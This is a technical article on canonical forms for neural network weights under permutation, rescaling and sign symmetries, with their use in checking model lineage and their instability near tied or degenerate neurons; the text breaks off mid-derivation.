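# Canonical forms for neural network weights and their instability near degenerate neurons

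## Why one network has many weight files, and what a canonical form is

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of numbers called weights, and a weight file stores that list. The file fully determines the network's behaviour, but many different files produce exactly the same behaviour, which makes it harder to tell from two files whether one model came from the other. A canonical form is a rule for rewriting every file in a standard way, so that files that differ only in how they record the same network become identical.

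Two neurons are enough to show the problem. A neuron here means one hidden unit together with its incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to the weighted input) and its outgoing weights. Take a single input $x$ and the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 4)$$

If the file lists incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight for each neuron in turn, it reads (2, −1, 3), (−1, 4, 5). At $x = 1$ the first neuron contributes 3 and the second 15, so the output is 18.

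Swapping the neurons changes the file to (−1, 4, 5), (2, −1, 3), but the output is still 18 because the order of a sum makes no difference. Doubling the second neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight then turns that neuron into (4, −2, 1.5). It still contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 at $x = 1$, and its contribution is unchanged at every other input too, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). The file is now (−1, 4, 5), (4, −2, 1.5), and all six numbers differ from the ones originally in their places. The cosine similarity between the original and final lists, a standard measure that is 1 for parallel lists and near 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.08. The two files look unrelated by this measure, but they represent the same function.

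### The symmetry transformations

A symmetry transformation is a change of the weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. For a layer $f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$ with activation function $\sigma$, neuron $j$ is the triple $(w_j, b_j, a_j)$. The first two formulas below follow the neuron-by-neuron notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). The other two come from *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025).

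- Permutation, for any activation that is the same for every neuron: $(w_j, b_j, a_j) \mapsto (w_{\pi(j)}, b_{\pi(j)}, a_{\pi(j)})$, where $\pi$ is any reordering of the layer.
- Positive scaling, for ReLU: $(w_j, b_j, a_j) \mapsto (\alpha w_j, \alpha b_j, \alpha^{-1} a_j)$, with a separate $\alpha > 0$ for each neuron if one likes.
- Sign flip, for the S-shaped function tanh, which satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$: $(w_j, b_j, a_j) \mapsto (-w_j, -b_j, -a_j)$.
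- Change of basis inside an attention head: $(W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O) \mapsto (W_Q M^{-1},\, W_K M^{\top},\, W_V N^{-1},\, N W_O)$, for any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$.

An attention head is the component of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that moves information between positions in a text. Its query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how strongly one position draws on another, and they affect the result only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Its value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what information the head passes along, and they matter only through the product $W_V W_O$. When the transformed matrices are multiplied in these products, $M^{-1}M$ and $N^{-1}N$ cancel, leaving the head's output unchanged. Whole heads can also be swapped, just as neurons can.

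The activation function determines which of these a checker has to handle. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that ReLU allows permutations combined with positive scalings, while GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows only permutations. The paper's table also lists only permutations for the sigmoid function, but it counts only changes that a matrix applied after the activation can undo. A canonical form built from the table alone would therefore miss the sign flip of a sigmoid neuron, which the textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes. The flip works because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), provided that the biases in the next layer absorb the constant.

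Real transformers restrict some of these transformations. Rotary position encodings permit only those $M$ that commute with the rotations they apply to queries and keys. Normalization layers with learned scales prevent a general change of basis in the activations that run between layers, and query heads that share one key-value head must all use the same $M$. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) describes a transformation that normalization adds. In RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, one can multiply a channel's learned scale by a constant and divide the matching input columns of the next matrices by the same constant without changing the network's output.

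A tanh layer with $H$ neurons has $H!$ orderings and $2^H$ choices of sign, which for ten neurons makes 3.7 billion equivalent files, as Reed and Marks calculate. A single layer of the language model Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits, so comparing two files by trying every ordering is impractical.

### Orbits, and three ways to compare across them

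The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all weight settings that symmetry transformations can produce from it. The two toy files above are in the same orbit. With ReLU, that orbit is infinite because $\alpha$ can be any positive number.

Choosing a canonical form, also called fixing the gauge, means picking one standard member of each orbit. The choice can be written as a function $C$ of the weights $\theta$, where $C(\theta)$ must lie in the orbit of $\theta$ and $C(g \cdot \theta) = C(\theta)$ must hold for every symmetry transformation $g$. For the toy network, it is enough to rescale each neuron until its incoming weight has size 1 and then list the neurons by decreasing outgoing weight. The original file and the disguised one both become (1, −0.5, 6), (−1, 4, 5). The checker can then test for an exact match, either number by number or by comparing cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic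 hash is a short string computed from a file that comes out completely different if anything in the file changes.

An invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that no symmetry transformation changes. In the toy network, one invariant is the sum of each neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. It equals 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1 for the original and −1 × 5 + 4 × 1.5 = 1 for the disguised copy, and computing it requires no sorting or rescaling. However, it loses information, since the network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ also has the value 1 but computes a different function. Different values of an invariant therefore prove that two files lie in different orbits, but equal values don't prove that they lie in the same one.

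Alignment to a reference transforms one model so that it lies as close as possible to a second, given model. Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, writes it as a minimization,

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\; d(g^{-1} \cdot \theta',\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $d$ is some distance between weight settings, $\theta'$ is the model under examination and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. Git Re-Basin, a method that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published in 2022, does this for permutations: it reorders the neurons of one network to maximize the inner product of its weights with those of the other.

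A canonical form and an alignment both output a complete set of weights that still runs as a network. An invariant outputs a number, a list or a matrix from which, in general, nobody can rebuild the network. The more practical difference is in the inputs. Canonical forms and invariants need one model at a time, so a registry could compute them once for every model it holds and look up each newcomer. An alignment exists only relative to its reference, and the checker has to run a fresh one for each pair. (The literature is loose about this. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), a method for generating network weights, applies the word "canonical" to weights aligned with a reference model. Change the reference, though, and the supposedly canonical weights change with it.)

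### What the checker is trying to find out

The checker has two weight files and a claim about them, usually that a developer trained a model from scratch or that the model does not derive from another particular model. Such claims are hard to look up. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million repositories, that its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of its models document no parentage.

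*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) defines two models as related if they inherit weights from a common ancestor, through fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning, quantization (storage at lower precision) or merging. A distilled student is unrelated to its teacher, however similarly the two behave, because it starts from fresh weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. The relation is symmetric, so weights that show shared ancestry do not by themselves show which model came first.

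Comparing weights directly can falsely suggest that two networks are related or hide that they are. In January 2026 the head of a Korean AI company alleged that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, which would have broken a government programme's rule that models be trained from scratch. He cited a 96.8% similarity between certain normalization parameters. The similarity was real but was poor evidence of descent. Upstage replied that those parameters look alike in nearly any pair of language models, and disclosed its training records in a public session; the accuser apologized the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

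Symmetry transformations can cause the opposite error, making a true descendant look unrelated. A cryptographic hash of the raw file fails after any change. Cosine similarity holds up much better under ordinary post-training, which leaves neurons in their places. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* attributes cosines above 0.99 to this preserved alignment, and permutations would disrupt the similarity measure it uses. Thakur and Khoury took fine-tuned descendants of four public models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and shuffled the neurons inside their layers without changing the functions the models computed. Cosine similarity to the parent lost more than 93% of its signal in every case, and for the chat version of Llama 2 it fell by 0.993, where the maximum similarity is 1. The shuffle requires no data or training, so a check that it defeats offers little protection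 against someone with a reason to cheat.

Some weight files are transformed for reasons other than disguise. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the standard converter to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, reorders rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type models. They had to reverse this reordering before they could match a converted copy to its parent. Choi studies developers who would transform their own models before release to make unauthorized edits harder. If two files match only after canonicalization, a checker can conclude that they share a function and an orbit, but not why they differed.

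### From search spaces to model lineage

The theory of canonical forms is much older than their use. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry of network weights in 1990. As Zhao and colleagues recount, he constructed a cone in the space of weights that contains a reordered copy of every network, and proved that a minimal search set exists, in which no two points are related by symmetry. Applying a canonical form to every network produces such a set. The hope was that training algorithms could search only this smaller region, but the idea had little success. Reed and Marks cite one experiment, on a tiny logic problem, in which a random-search method ran in about half the time, but they see no good reason for gradient descent to stay inside one cone when all the cones are identical.

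Hecht-Nielsen also asked whether permutations and sign flips were the only symmetries. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that they are for tanh networks with one hidden layer, provided no smaller network computes the same function. A year later, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that these transformations form a group, and derived simple equations for minimal search sets. In 1997, Rüger and Ossen proposed an explicit algorithm that flips neurons' signs where needed to make every bias positive, then sorts each layer by bias. Farrugia-Roberts observed in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) that this algorithm can give different results for equivalent networks with redundant neurons, and provided an algorithm for single-hidden-layer tanh networks that gives the same result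 for all equivalent networks.

Interest in lineage came later, once people began to publish, modify and republish large models. Bin Adil and Aamir count at least ten papers between 2024 and 2026 that detect descent from weights. Canonical forms have also continued to appear in other work. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which studies networks for lattice quantum field theory, selects a unique member of each orbit under changes of basis, permutations and sign flips. Its proof of uniqueness assumes that a particular weight matrix has full rank, a condition the paper describes as generic for trained weights.

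Such an assumption is usually harmless when the aim is to remove redundancy from a single network. It is more worrying for a checker, because the second file has often undergone a perturbation, meaning a small weight change that is not a symmetry, such as rounding, quantization or fine-tuning. Even a file disguised only by symmetries is slightly perturbed, because computers round. Thakur and Khoury counted the function as preserved if the outputs of their transformed models changed by no more than one part in ten thousand. For a checker, slightly different weights should therefore have slightly different canonical forms. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) lists this property as a requirement, but a theorem on continuity shows that no canonical form for such networks can have it everywhere.

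The failures occur mainly in three cases. The first is a near-tie, where two neurons' sort keys, the numbers used to order them, are so close that a perturbation can swap the neurons in the sorted file. The second is repeated or nearly repeated singular values in attention heads. The usual canonical form for a head takes its axes from a singular value decomposition, and a perturbation can rotate those axes through large angles when two singular values are nearly equal. The third is dead or duplicate neurons. Dead neurons contribute nothing or only a constant to the output, and both kinds leave some weights undetermined by the function, so two files can compute the same function but lie in different orbits.

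## Fixing the scale and sign of each neuron

A canonical form has to list neurons in some order. An obvious choice is to sort them by the norm of their incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), but for ReLU neurons this works only after the checker has fixed each neuron's scale. Suppose one neuron has incoming norm 5 and another has norm 1. Rescaling the second by a factor of 10 gives it the larger norm without changing the function. Because the factor can be any positive number, rescaling can put the neurons in a layer in any order.

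Rescaling preserves the product of a neuron's incoming norm $n_{\text{in}}$ and outgoing norm $n_{\text{out}}$. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, takes logarithms to separate what changes from what doesn't. A rescaling by $\alpha$ adds $2\log\alpha$ to $\log n_{\text{in}} - \log n_{\text{out}}$ and leaves $\log n_{\text{in}} + \log n_{\text{out}}$ unchanged, so a scale rule sets the difference but cannot change the sum.

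GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, need no rule for fixing scale because they allow no rescaling (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026).

### Three rules for the scale

For a neuron $(w, b, a)$, with incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the rules are:

- Unit incoming norm: $(w, b, a) \mapsto (w/n_{\text{in}},\; b/n_{\text{in}},\; n_{\text{in}}\,a)$.
- Balanced norms: $(w, b, a) \mapsto (s w,\; s b,\; a/s)$ with $s = \sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, which makes both norms equal to $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}$.
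- Smallest total norm: choose the factors of all neurons in the network together, so that the sum of all squared weights, leaving out biases, is as small as possible.

A neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and a single outgoing weight of 0.2 has an incoming norm of 5, so its balancing factor is $\sqrt{0.2/5} = 0.2$. Multiplying the incoming weights by this factor gives (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, and dividing the outgoing weight by it gives 1. A rescaled copy of the neuron, with incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.02, has a balancing factor of 0.02 and the same weights after balancing.

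The unit-norm rule gives the same answer here only because the two norms multiply to 1. If the outgoing weight were 0.8, balancing would give (1.2, 1.6) and 2, while the unit-norm rule would give (0.6, 0.8) and 4. After balancing, the checker can sort by either norm, but the unit-norm rule makes all incoming norms 1, so the checker has to sort by something else, such as the outgoing norm.

With one hidden layer, the second and third rules coincide. Rescaling a neuron by $s$ makes its share of the total $s^2 n_{\text{in}}^2 + n_{\text{out}}^2/s^2$. The product of these two terms does not depend on $s$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which is the balanced case. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same unique minimum.

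*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the unit-norm rule to make the directions of different neurons' weights comparable. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, applies the rule before training a model that generates weights, and for classifiers also normalizes the last layer as a whole. A checker should not normalize the last layer this way, because shrinking all the final scores by a common factor keeps the top-ranked class but changes the probabilities. This isn't a symmetry transformation, and it could make two different functions look the same.

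None of these rules is the natural one. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, define a whole family, with a parameter $\gamma$ that runs from 0 to 1 and covers unit incoming norm, balance and unit outgoing norm. They needed a canonical form because a standard method for estimating a network's uncertainty gave different answers for rescaled copies of the same network; after canonicalization the answers agreed. They choose $\gamma$ by its fit to the training data, which suits their purpose, but a checker would have to fix it in advance for all models. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, find that several plausible criteria, such as the smallest weights or the smallest gradient, select the same rescaling in toy examples but not in larger models. (They also describe a way to avoid the choice. The products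 of weights along each path through a network are invariants under rescaling, but a ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, has about $10^{53}$ paths.)

Programmers often add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each norm to avoid dividing by zero, but this breaks the balanced rule. The factor becomes $\sqrt{(n_{\text{out}}+\varepsilon)/(n_{\text{in}}+\varepsilon)}$, and the result depends on the neuron's original scale. With an exaggerated $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the neuron (3, 4) with outgoing weight 0.2 gets an incoming norm of about 1.02, while its rescaled copy (30, 40) with outgoing weight 0.02 gets about 1.22. It is safer to use the exact formula and set aside neurons with a norm near zero, which need separate treatment anyway.

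### Several layers at once

In a deeper network, one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the layers' scales interact. If $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix of factors for layer $k$, and $W_k$ holds that layer's incoming weights with one row per neuron, rescaling gives

$$W_k \mapsto D_k\, W_k\, D_{k-1}^{-1}.$$

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the same relation, in which every matrix except the first and last scales by the ratio of the surrounding layers' factors. Suppose a second-layer neuron has incoming weights (1, 1) from two first-layer neurons, and the checker rescales those two neurons by 0.2 and 10. The incoming weights become (5, 0.1), which changes their direction and increases their norm from 1.4 to 5.0. Even comparing directions in the second layer therefore means little until the first layer's scale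 is fixed.

The unit-norm rule can be applied in a single pass that starts at the first hidden layer and works forward, because normalizing a layer changes only its own incoming weights and those of the next layer. A single pass is not enough for the balanced rule, because balancing one layer upsets the balance of its neighbours on both sides.

Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, solve this with an algorithm they call ENorm. It is a coordinate descent, which means that it minimizes the total norm by adjusting one group of factors at a time:

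1. Start with the weights as they are, with every factor equal to 1.
2. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, compute the incoming and outgoing norms.
3. Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
4. Do the same for the next hidden layer, using the incoming weights that step 3 has just changed, and so on to the last hidden layer.
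5. Return to the first hidden layer and repeat until the weights stop changing.

For example, in a network with one neuron per layer and weights 1, 1 and 64, the first neuron is already balanced. Balancing the second changes the weights to 1, 8 and 8, which unbalances the first. The weights are 2.83, 4.76 and 4.76 after the second sweep and 3.67, 4.18 and 4.18 after the third, and they converge to 4, 4 and 4. The product is still 64, but the sum of squares has fallen from 4,098 to 48.

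Stock and colleagues prove that for fully connected ReLU networks the sweeps converge to a unique minimum, provided that every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. When each factor is replaced by its logarithm, the total becomes a sum of exponentials, which is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and so has at most one minimum. The condition on the neurons ensures that a minimum exists, since rescaling could shrink the incoming weights of a neuron without outgoing weights forever. A rescaled copy is another starting point on the same orbit, so a checker will get the same limit from it. The theorem covers only rescaling, so the neurons still need sorting. A program also has to stop after finitely many sweeps, so two copies will agree only to within its stopping tolerance.

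The paper's experiments mostly concern training. In one sanity check, Stock and colleagues took a random network with 20 intermediate layers, multiplied the weights of one layer by 1.2 and those of another by 0.8, and found that repeated sweeps rebalanced it. For the training experiments, they ran a sweep after every training step. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 69.7% accuracy with batches of 32 images, against 68.0% with batch normalization, the usual method. With batches of 256, it reached 71.1%, against 71.4%. Results on the deeper ResNet-50 were unsatisfactory, which they linked to the difficulty of training learned skip connections without batch normalization. That is a problem with training rather than with the canonical form, but skip connections also matter to a checker, because a plain skip connection adds one layer's output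 to another's, so both must use the same factors. ENorm handles only skip connections with weights of their own. Even for these, it uses an approximate formula for the factors between blocks, and the uniqueness proof doesn't cover that formula.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, call the same minimization the minimum-mass problem, where the mass is the sum of squared weights without biases. They also prove that the minimum is unique when the problem is non-degenerate, but find it with a general convex solver instead of sweeps. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the squared weights, favours the smallest member of each orbit, and a network that exactly minimizes the penalized loss must be balanced. However, when Laurent and colleagues trained copies of OptuNet, a 392-weight classifier of handwritten digits,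 with weight decay, none reached its minimum mass. A checker therefore can't assume that training has already done the scale step.

They used the unit-norm rule for their larger comparisons because the solver was slower. Removing scale and order did not always reduce distances. For ResNet-18 networks, their measure of the distance between two collections of networks fell in some cases, from 9.5 to 4.9 in one, and rose in others, from 0.7 to 4.5.

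Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, used the smallest-total-norm rule to look for chance matches between independently trained networks. They trained 320,000 networks, each with five hidden layers of five neurons, to fit the same function. They then rescaled each network to its smallest total norm, sorted its neurons, and measured the distances between a million random pairs of networks. The closest pairs were about 4 apart. If independent runs on identical data don't match even in networks this small, chance is a poor explanation for a match between two large models.

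Terin's soft gauge fixing looks similar but has a different use. It adds to the training loss $\lambda$ times the penalty

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\bigl[\log(n_{\text{in},i}+\varepsilon) - \log(n_{\text{out},i}+\varepsilon)\bigr]^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of hidden neurons. The penalty is zero when every neuron is balanced. Because it only pulls the weights towards balance while training continues, the finished network is usually near the canonical member of its orbit and not at it. It also changes which function the network learns. Terin tested it on a one-dimensional regression with 20 neurons. A weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.05$) left the validation error practically unchanged, at 0.516 against 0.517, while a strong one ($\lambda = 0.5$) raised it to 0.63. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training stayed stable at a learning rate where it otherwise became unstable, though the error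 was higher. The penalty may help training, but a checker with a finished file needs the exact rule.

The rules also differ in how many layers change when one weight is perturbed. In the three-weight network above, suppose fine-tuning raises the last weight by 10%, from 64 to 70.4. Under the unit-norm rule, the canonical weights go from 1, 1, 64 to 1, 1, 70.4, so the first two layers still match exactly. Under the smallest-total-norm rule, all three weights go from 4 to about 4.13. The total change is smaller, but a layer-by-layer comparison no longer shows that fine-tuning touched only the last weight. Under both rules, small changes in the weights produce small changes in the rescaled weights as long as norms stay well away from zero.

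### Gated neurons

Many current language models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. With biases left out, neuron $j$ contributes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\, d_j,$$

where $g_j$ comes from the gate projection, $u_j$ from the up projection and $d_j$ from the down projection. Multiplying $u_j$ by a constant and dividing $d_j$ by the same constant changes nothing. If the up projection has a bias, it scales along with $u_j$, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that the gate's weights and the down projection's bias stay as they are. The gate cannot take part, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains, because SiLU(cz) is not c SiLU(z).

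This rescaling doesn't change the norm of $g_j$, so the checker can sort neurons by that norm before fixing any scales. The learned scales of a preceding normalization layer can still affect the norm, so the checker should first multiply them into the matrices applied to that layer's output. Balancing $u_j$ against $d_j$ takes one step per neuron, without repeated sweeps, because each gated MLP has only one hidden layer and its factors don't enter the next MLP.

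The constant can also be negative, and balancing the norms does not determine its sign. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for any invertible diagonal matrix, which includes factors of −1.

### Signs

Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron negates all its weights and its bias, while flipping a gated neuron negates only $u_j$, its bias if it has one, and $d_j$. To choose between the two versions, we can pick a number that changes sign with the neuron and require it to be positive. Rüger and Ossen used the bias. Without biases, we could use the first incoming weight or the sum of all incoming weights.

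Unlike the scale rules, every such rule jumps where the deciding number is zero. Suppose a tanh neuron has incoming weights (3, 4), bias 0.001 and outgoing weight 2. A rule that makes the bias positive leaves this neuron unchanged. If a perturbation moves the bias to −0.001, the rule flips all the signs, giving incoming weights (−3, −4), bias 0.001 and outgoing weight −2. The two versions of the neuron are 0.002 apart before the rule is applied and 10.8 apart after it.

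In a wide layer, some neurons will almost always have a deciding weight this close to zero. Suppose the deciding weights are normally distributed around zero, and a perturbation adds independent normal noise with 1% of their standard deviation. Each weight then changes sign with probability $\arctan(0.01)/\pi$, or about 0.3%. In a layer of 11,008 gated neurons, the width in Llama 2 7B, about 35 would flip. Each flip moves a neuron by twice its norm. If the neurons have similar norms, the relative distance between the two versions of the up and down projections rises from 1% to about 11%, nearly all of it due to those 35 neurons.

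Choosing the sign by the sum of the incoming weights doesn't help, because the noise in the sum grows along with the sum. Another rule makes the incoming weight with the largest magnitude positive, so the sign depends on a number far from zero. The canonical form then jumps where two weights of opposite sign tie for the largest magnitude. For example, incoming weights (1, −1.001) become (−1, 1.001), but the nearly identical weights (1.001, −1) stay as they are. Among thousands of weights, the two largest are often close in magnitude, so this rule may well flip more neurons than the simpler rules.

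### Rounding and powers of two

Sign flips are exact on a computer, but most rescalings are not. Computers store a weight in floating point, as a fixed number of binary digits times a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the result is exact as long as it stays within the format's range. Other factors generally produce more digits than the format can hold, so the computer rounds the result. In double precision, multiplying 0.1 by 3 and then dividing by 3 gives 0.10000000000000002.

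Rounding errors from rescaling barely change a network's output. Terin applied 200 random rescalings to trained networks in double precision, and the average change in output never exceeded about $1.1 \times 10^{-17}$. But rounding is still enough to change a cryptographic hash of the weights. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, one rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. If someone rescales the weights by arbitrary factors and saves them in that format, no scale rule can restore the lost digits, and an exact match will normally fail even though they applied only symmetries. Reordering neurons can have a similar but much smaller effect, because adding the same squares in a different order can change the last digit of a norm, and therefore the weights divided by that norm.

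A checker could keep the scale rule exact by multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by the power of two that brings their norm to at least 1 and below 2. Incoming weights (3, 4) have norm 5, and dividing them by 4 gives (0.75, 1), with norm 1.25. A copy rescaled by 8 has norm 40, and dividing by 32 gives exactly the same weights. But a copy rescaled by 3 has norm 15 and ends up with norm 1.875, so the rule gives a canonical form only for rescalings by powers of two.

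Dividing by a power of two also introduces jumps that the other scale rules don't have. A neuron with norm 3.999 is divided by 2 and ends up with norm about 2, while one with norm 4.001 is divided by 4 and ends up with norm about 1. A perturbation that pushes a neuron's norm past 4 therefore halves its canonical incoming weights and doubles its outgoing ones. If a layer's norms cluster around a power of two, light fine-tuning could do this to many neurons at once.

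## Sorting neurons, and what nearly equal norms do to the order

Once a checker has fixed the scale and sign of every neuron, two disguised copies of a layer can differ only in the order of their neurons. Sorting removes this last difference. For each hidden layer, the checker takes four steps:

1. Compute a sort key for every neuron, such as the norm of its incoming weights.
2. List the neurons from the largest key to the smallest.
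3. Rearrange the layer's incoming weights and biases into that order.
4. Rearrange the next layer's incoming weights to match, so that every neuron keeps its own outgoing weights.

In a gated MLP, step 3 covers the gate and up projections and step 4 covers the down projection. Sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps (*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, 2021), so sorting the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama 2 7B takes only about 150,000 comparisons.

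### Choosing the key

No order is the natural one. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* illustrates this with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which come out as 1, 3, 2 if we sort them alphabetically by their English names. For neurons, the usual keys are:

- The norm of the incoming or outgoing weights.
- The bias, which Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, recommend as one option, following a 2017 proposal by Pourzanjani and colleagues.
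- The first incoming weight. Laurent and colleagues prefer it to the bias because many layers have no biases.
- The largest incoming weight, or the sum of all incoming weights.
- Lexicographic order, which works like a dictionary: compare the first incoming weights, then the second if the first are equal, and so on.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* also lists keys based on a neuron's activity, such as its average output or how often it is active. These keys need input data, and different data can give a different order.

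The scaling rule limits which norm can serve as the sort key. Unit-norm scaling sets every incoming norm to 1, so sorting by incoming norm would order the neurons by their rounding errors. With one hidden layer, sorting by outgoing norm after unit-norm scaling gives the same order as sorting by either norm after balancing, because both keys increase with the product of each neuron's original incoming and outgoing norms.

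In a network with several hidden layers, it also matters whether a sort key depends on the order of the previous layer. Suppose two second-layer neurons have incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 1). Swapping the two first-layer neurons changes these to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which reverses the second-layer neurons' lexicographic order even though each still computes the same function. Norms, sums, largest weights and biases avoid this problem because they don't depend on the previous layer's order.

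A checker can use lexicographic order by sorting the first hidden layer and working forward, but errors spread from layer to layer. If a perturbation swaps the first two neurons of one layer, every neuron in the next layer gets a different first weight, and the whole layer may be reshuffled. When neurons are sorted by norm, a sorting mistake in one layer does not change the order of the next. Lexicographic order is therefore safer as a tie-breaker than as the main sort key.

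### Exact ties

Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, study networks that take other networks' weights as input. As a step in showing what such networks can compute, they prove that sorting neurons by bias works if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. Each layer then has exactly one sorted order, so all reordered copies of a network give the same sorted weights. Small enough changes to the weights don't alter this order, so the sorted weights are a continuous function of the original ones. The same holds for sorting by incoming norm if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal norms.

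The exclusion set has zero volume in the space of weights, so randomly drawn real-valued weights have zero probability of falling in it. Stored weights, however, can take only finitely many values. Dayan and colleagues tested 60,000 small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, each trained to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit. They rounded the biases in each layer to evenly spaced levels. With 16 bits per bias, 97.98% of the networks had no ties. The share fell to 72.66% with 12 bits and 0.62% with 8 bits, even though the rounded networks still drew recognizable digits.

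These figures fit a simple count of pairs. If ties are rare and roughly independent, the share of networks with no ties is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the expected number of tied pairs. The three shares correspond to $m$ = 0.020, 0.32 and 5.1. Each removal of four bits makes the spacing between levels 16 times wider and increases $m$ by a factor of about 16.

The high share at 16 bits doesn't hold for large models. Each of these networks has only 992 pairs of neurons that could tie, while a layer of 11,008 neurons has 60.6 million. If its biases were distributed in the same way and stored at 16 bits, that layer would have about 1,200 tied pairs.

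Using more keys helps. At 8 bits, about 80% of the networks had no ties in at least one of six keys (the bias and five kinds of norm). A checker could go through a fixed list of keys and sort by the first one without ties. This rule is well defined on exact copies, but a perturbation that creates or removes one tie would switch the key and rearrange the entire layer.

### From ties to near-ties

The exclusion set has zero volume, but the region near it does not, and a perturbation can move a network across the set. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (3, 4) and (5, 0.01). Their norms are 5 and 5.00001, so sorting by decreasing norm puts the second neuron first. If fine-tuning changes the first neuron's weights to (3, 4.001), its norm becomes 5.0008 and it now comes first. The two versions of the layer are 0.001 apart before sorting and 6.3 apart afterwards. The size of this jump depends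 on how different the two neurons' weights are, however close their norms.

The sorted keys barely change in this example, and the jump occurs only because whole neurons move with their keys. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same discontinuity for sets of feature vectors and avoids it by sorting each feature separately. For a layer, this would mean sorting the first weights of all neurons, separately sorting the second weights, and so on. The result is continuous, but it loses the information about which weights belong to the same neuron, so it is an invariant (for a fixed order of the inputs) and not a canonical form.

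A perturbation cannot change the order if it moves every key by less than half the smallest gap between keys. Similarly, Dold and colleagues prove that if a continuous path through the space of weights meets no permutation symmetries, some tube of positive width around it contains none either. Their theorem doesn't give the tube's width, which is the important part for a checker and is tiny in a large layer.

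### Counting inversions

The expected number of inversions depends on how closely spaced the keys are and how far a perturbation moves them. Assume the $n$ keys in a layer are drawn independently from a distribution with density $p$, and the perturbation adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to each key, where $\delta$ is small compared with the spread of the keys.

Consider two neurons. Their keys are nearly equal if both fall near the same value $k$, so the density of their difference at zero is $\int p(k)^2\,dk$. The perturbation changes this difference by some amount $D$, which is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$. It reverses the pair if the original difference was smaller than $|D|$ and had the opposite sign. Such differences fill an interval of length $|D|$ next to zero, so the probability of a reversal is about $|D|\int p^2$. The average of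 $|D|$ is $2\delta/\sqrt{\pi}$, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, which gives

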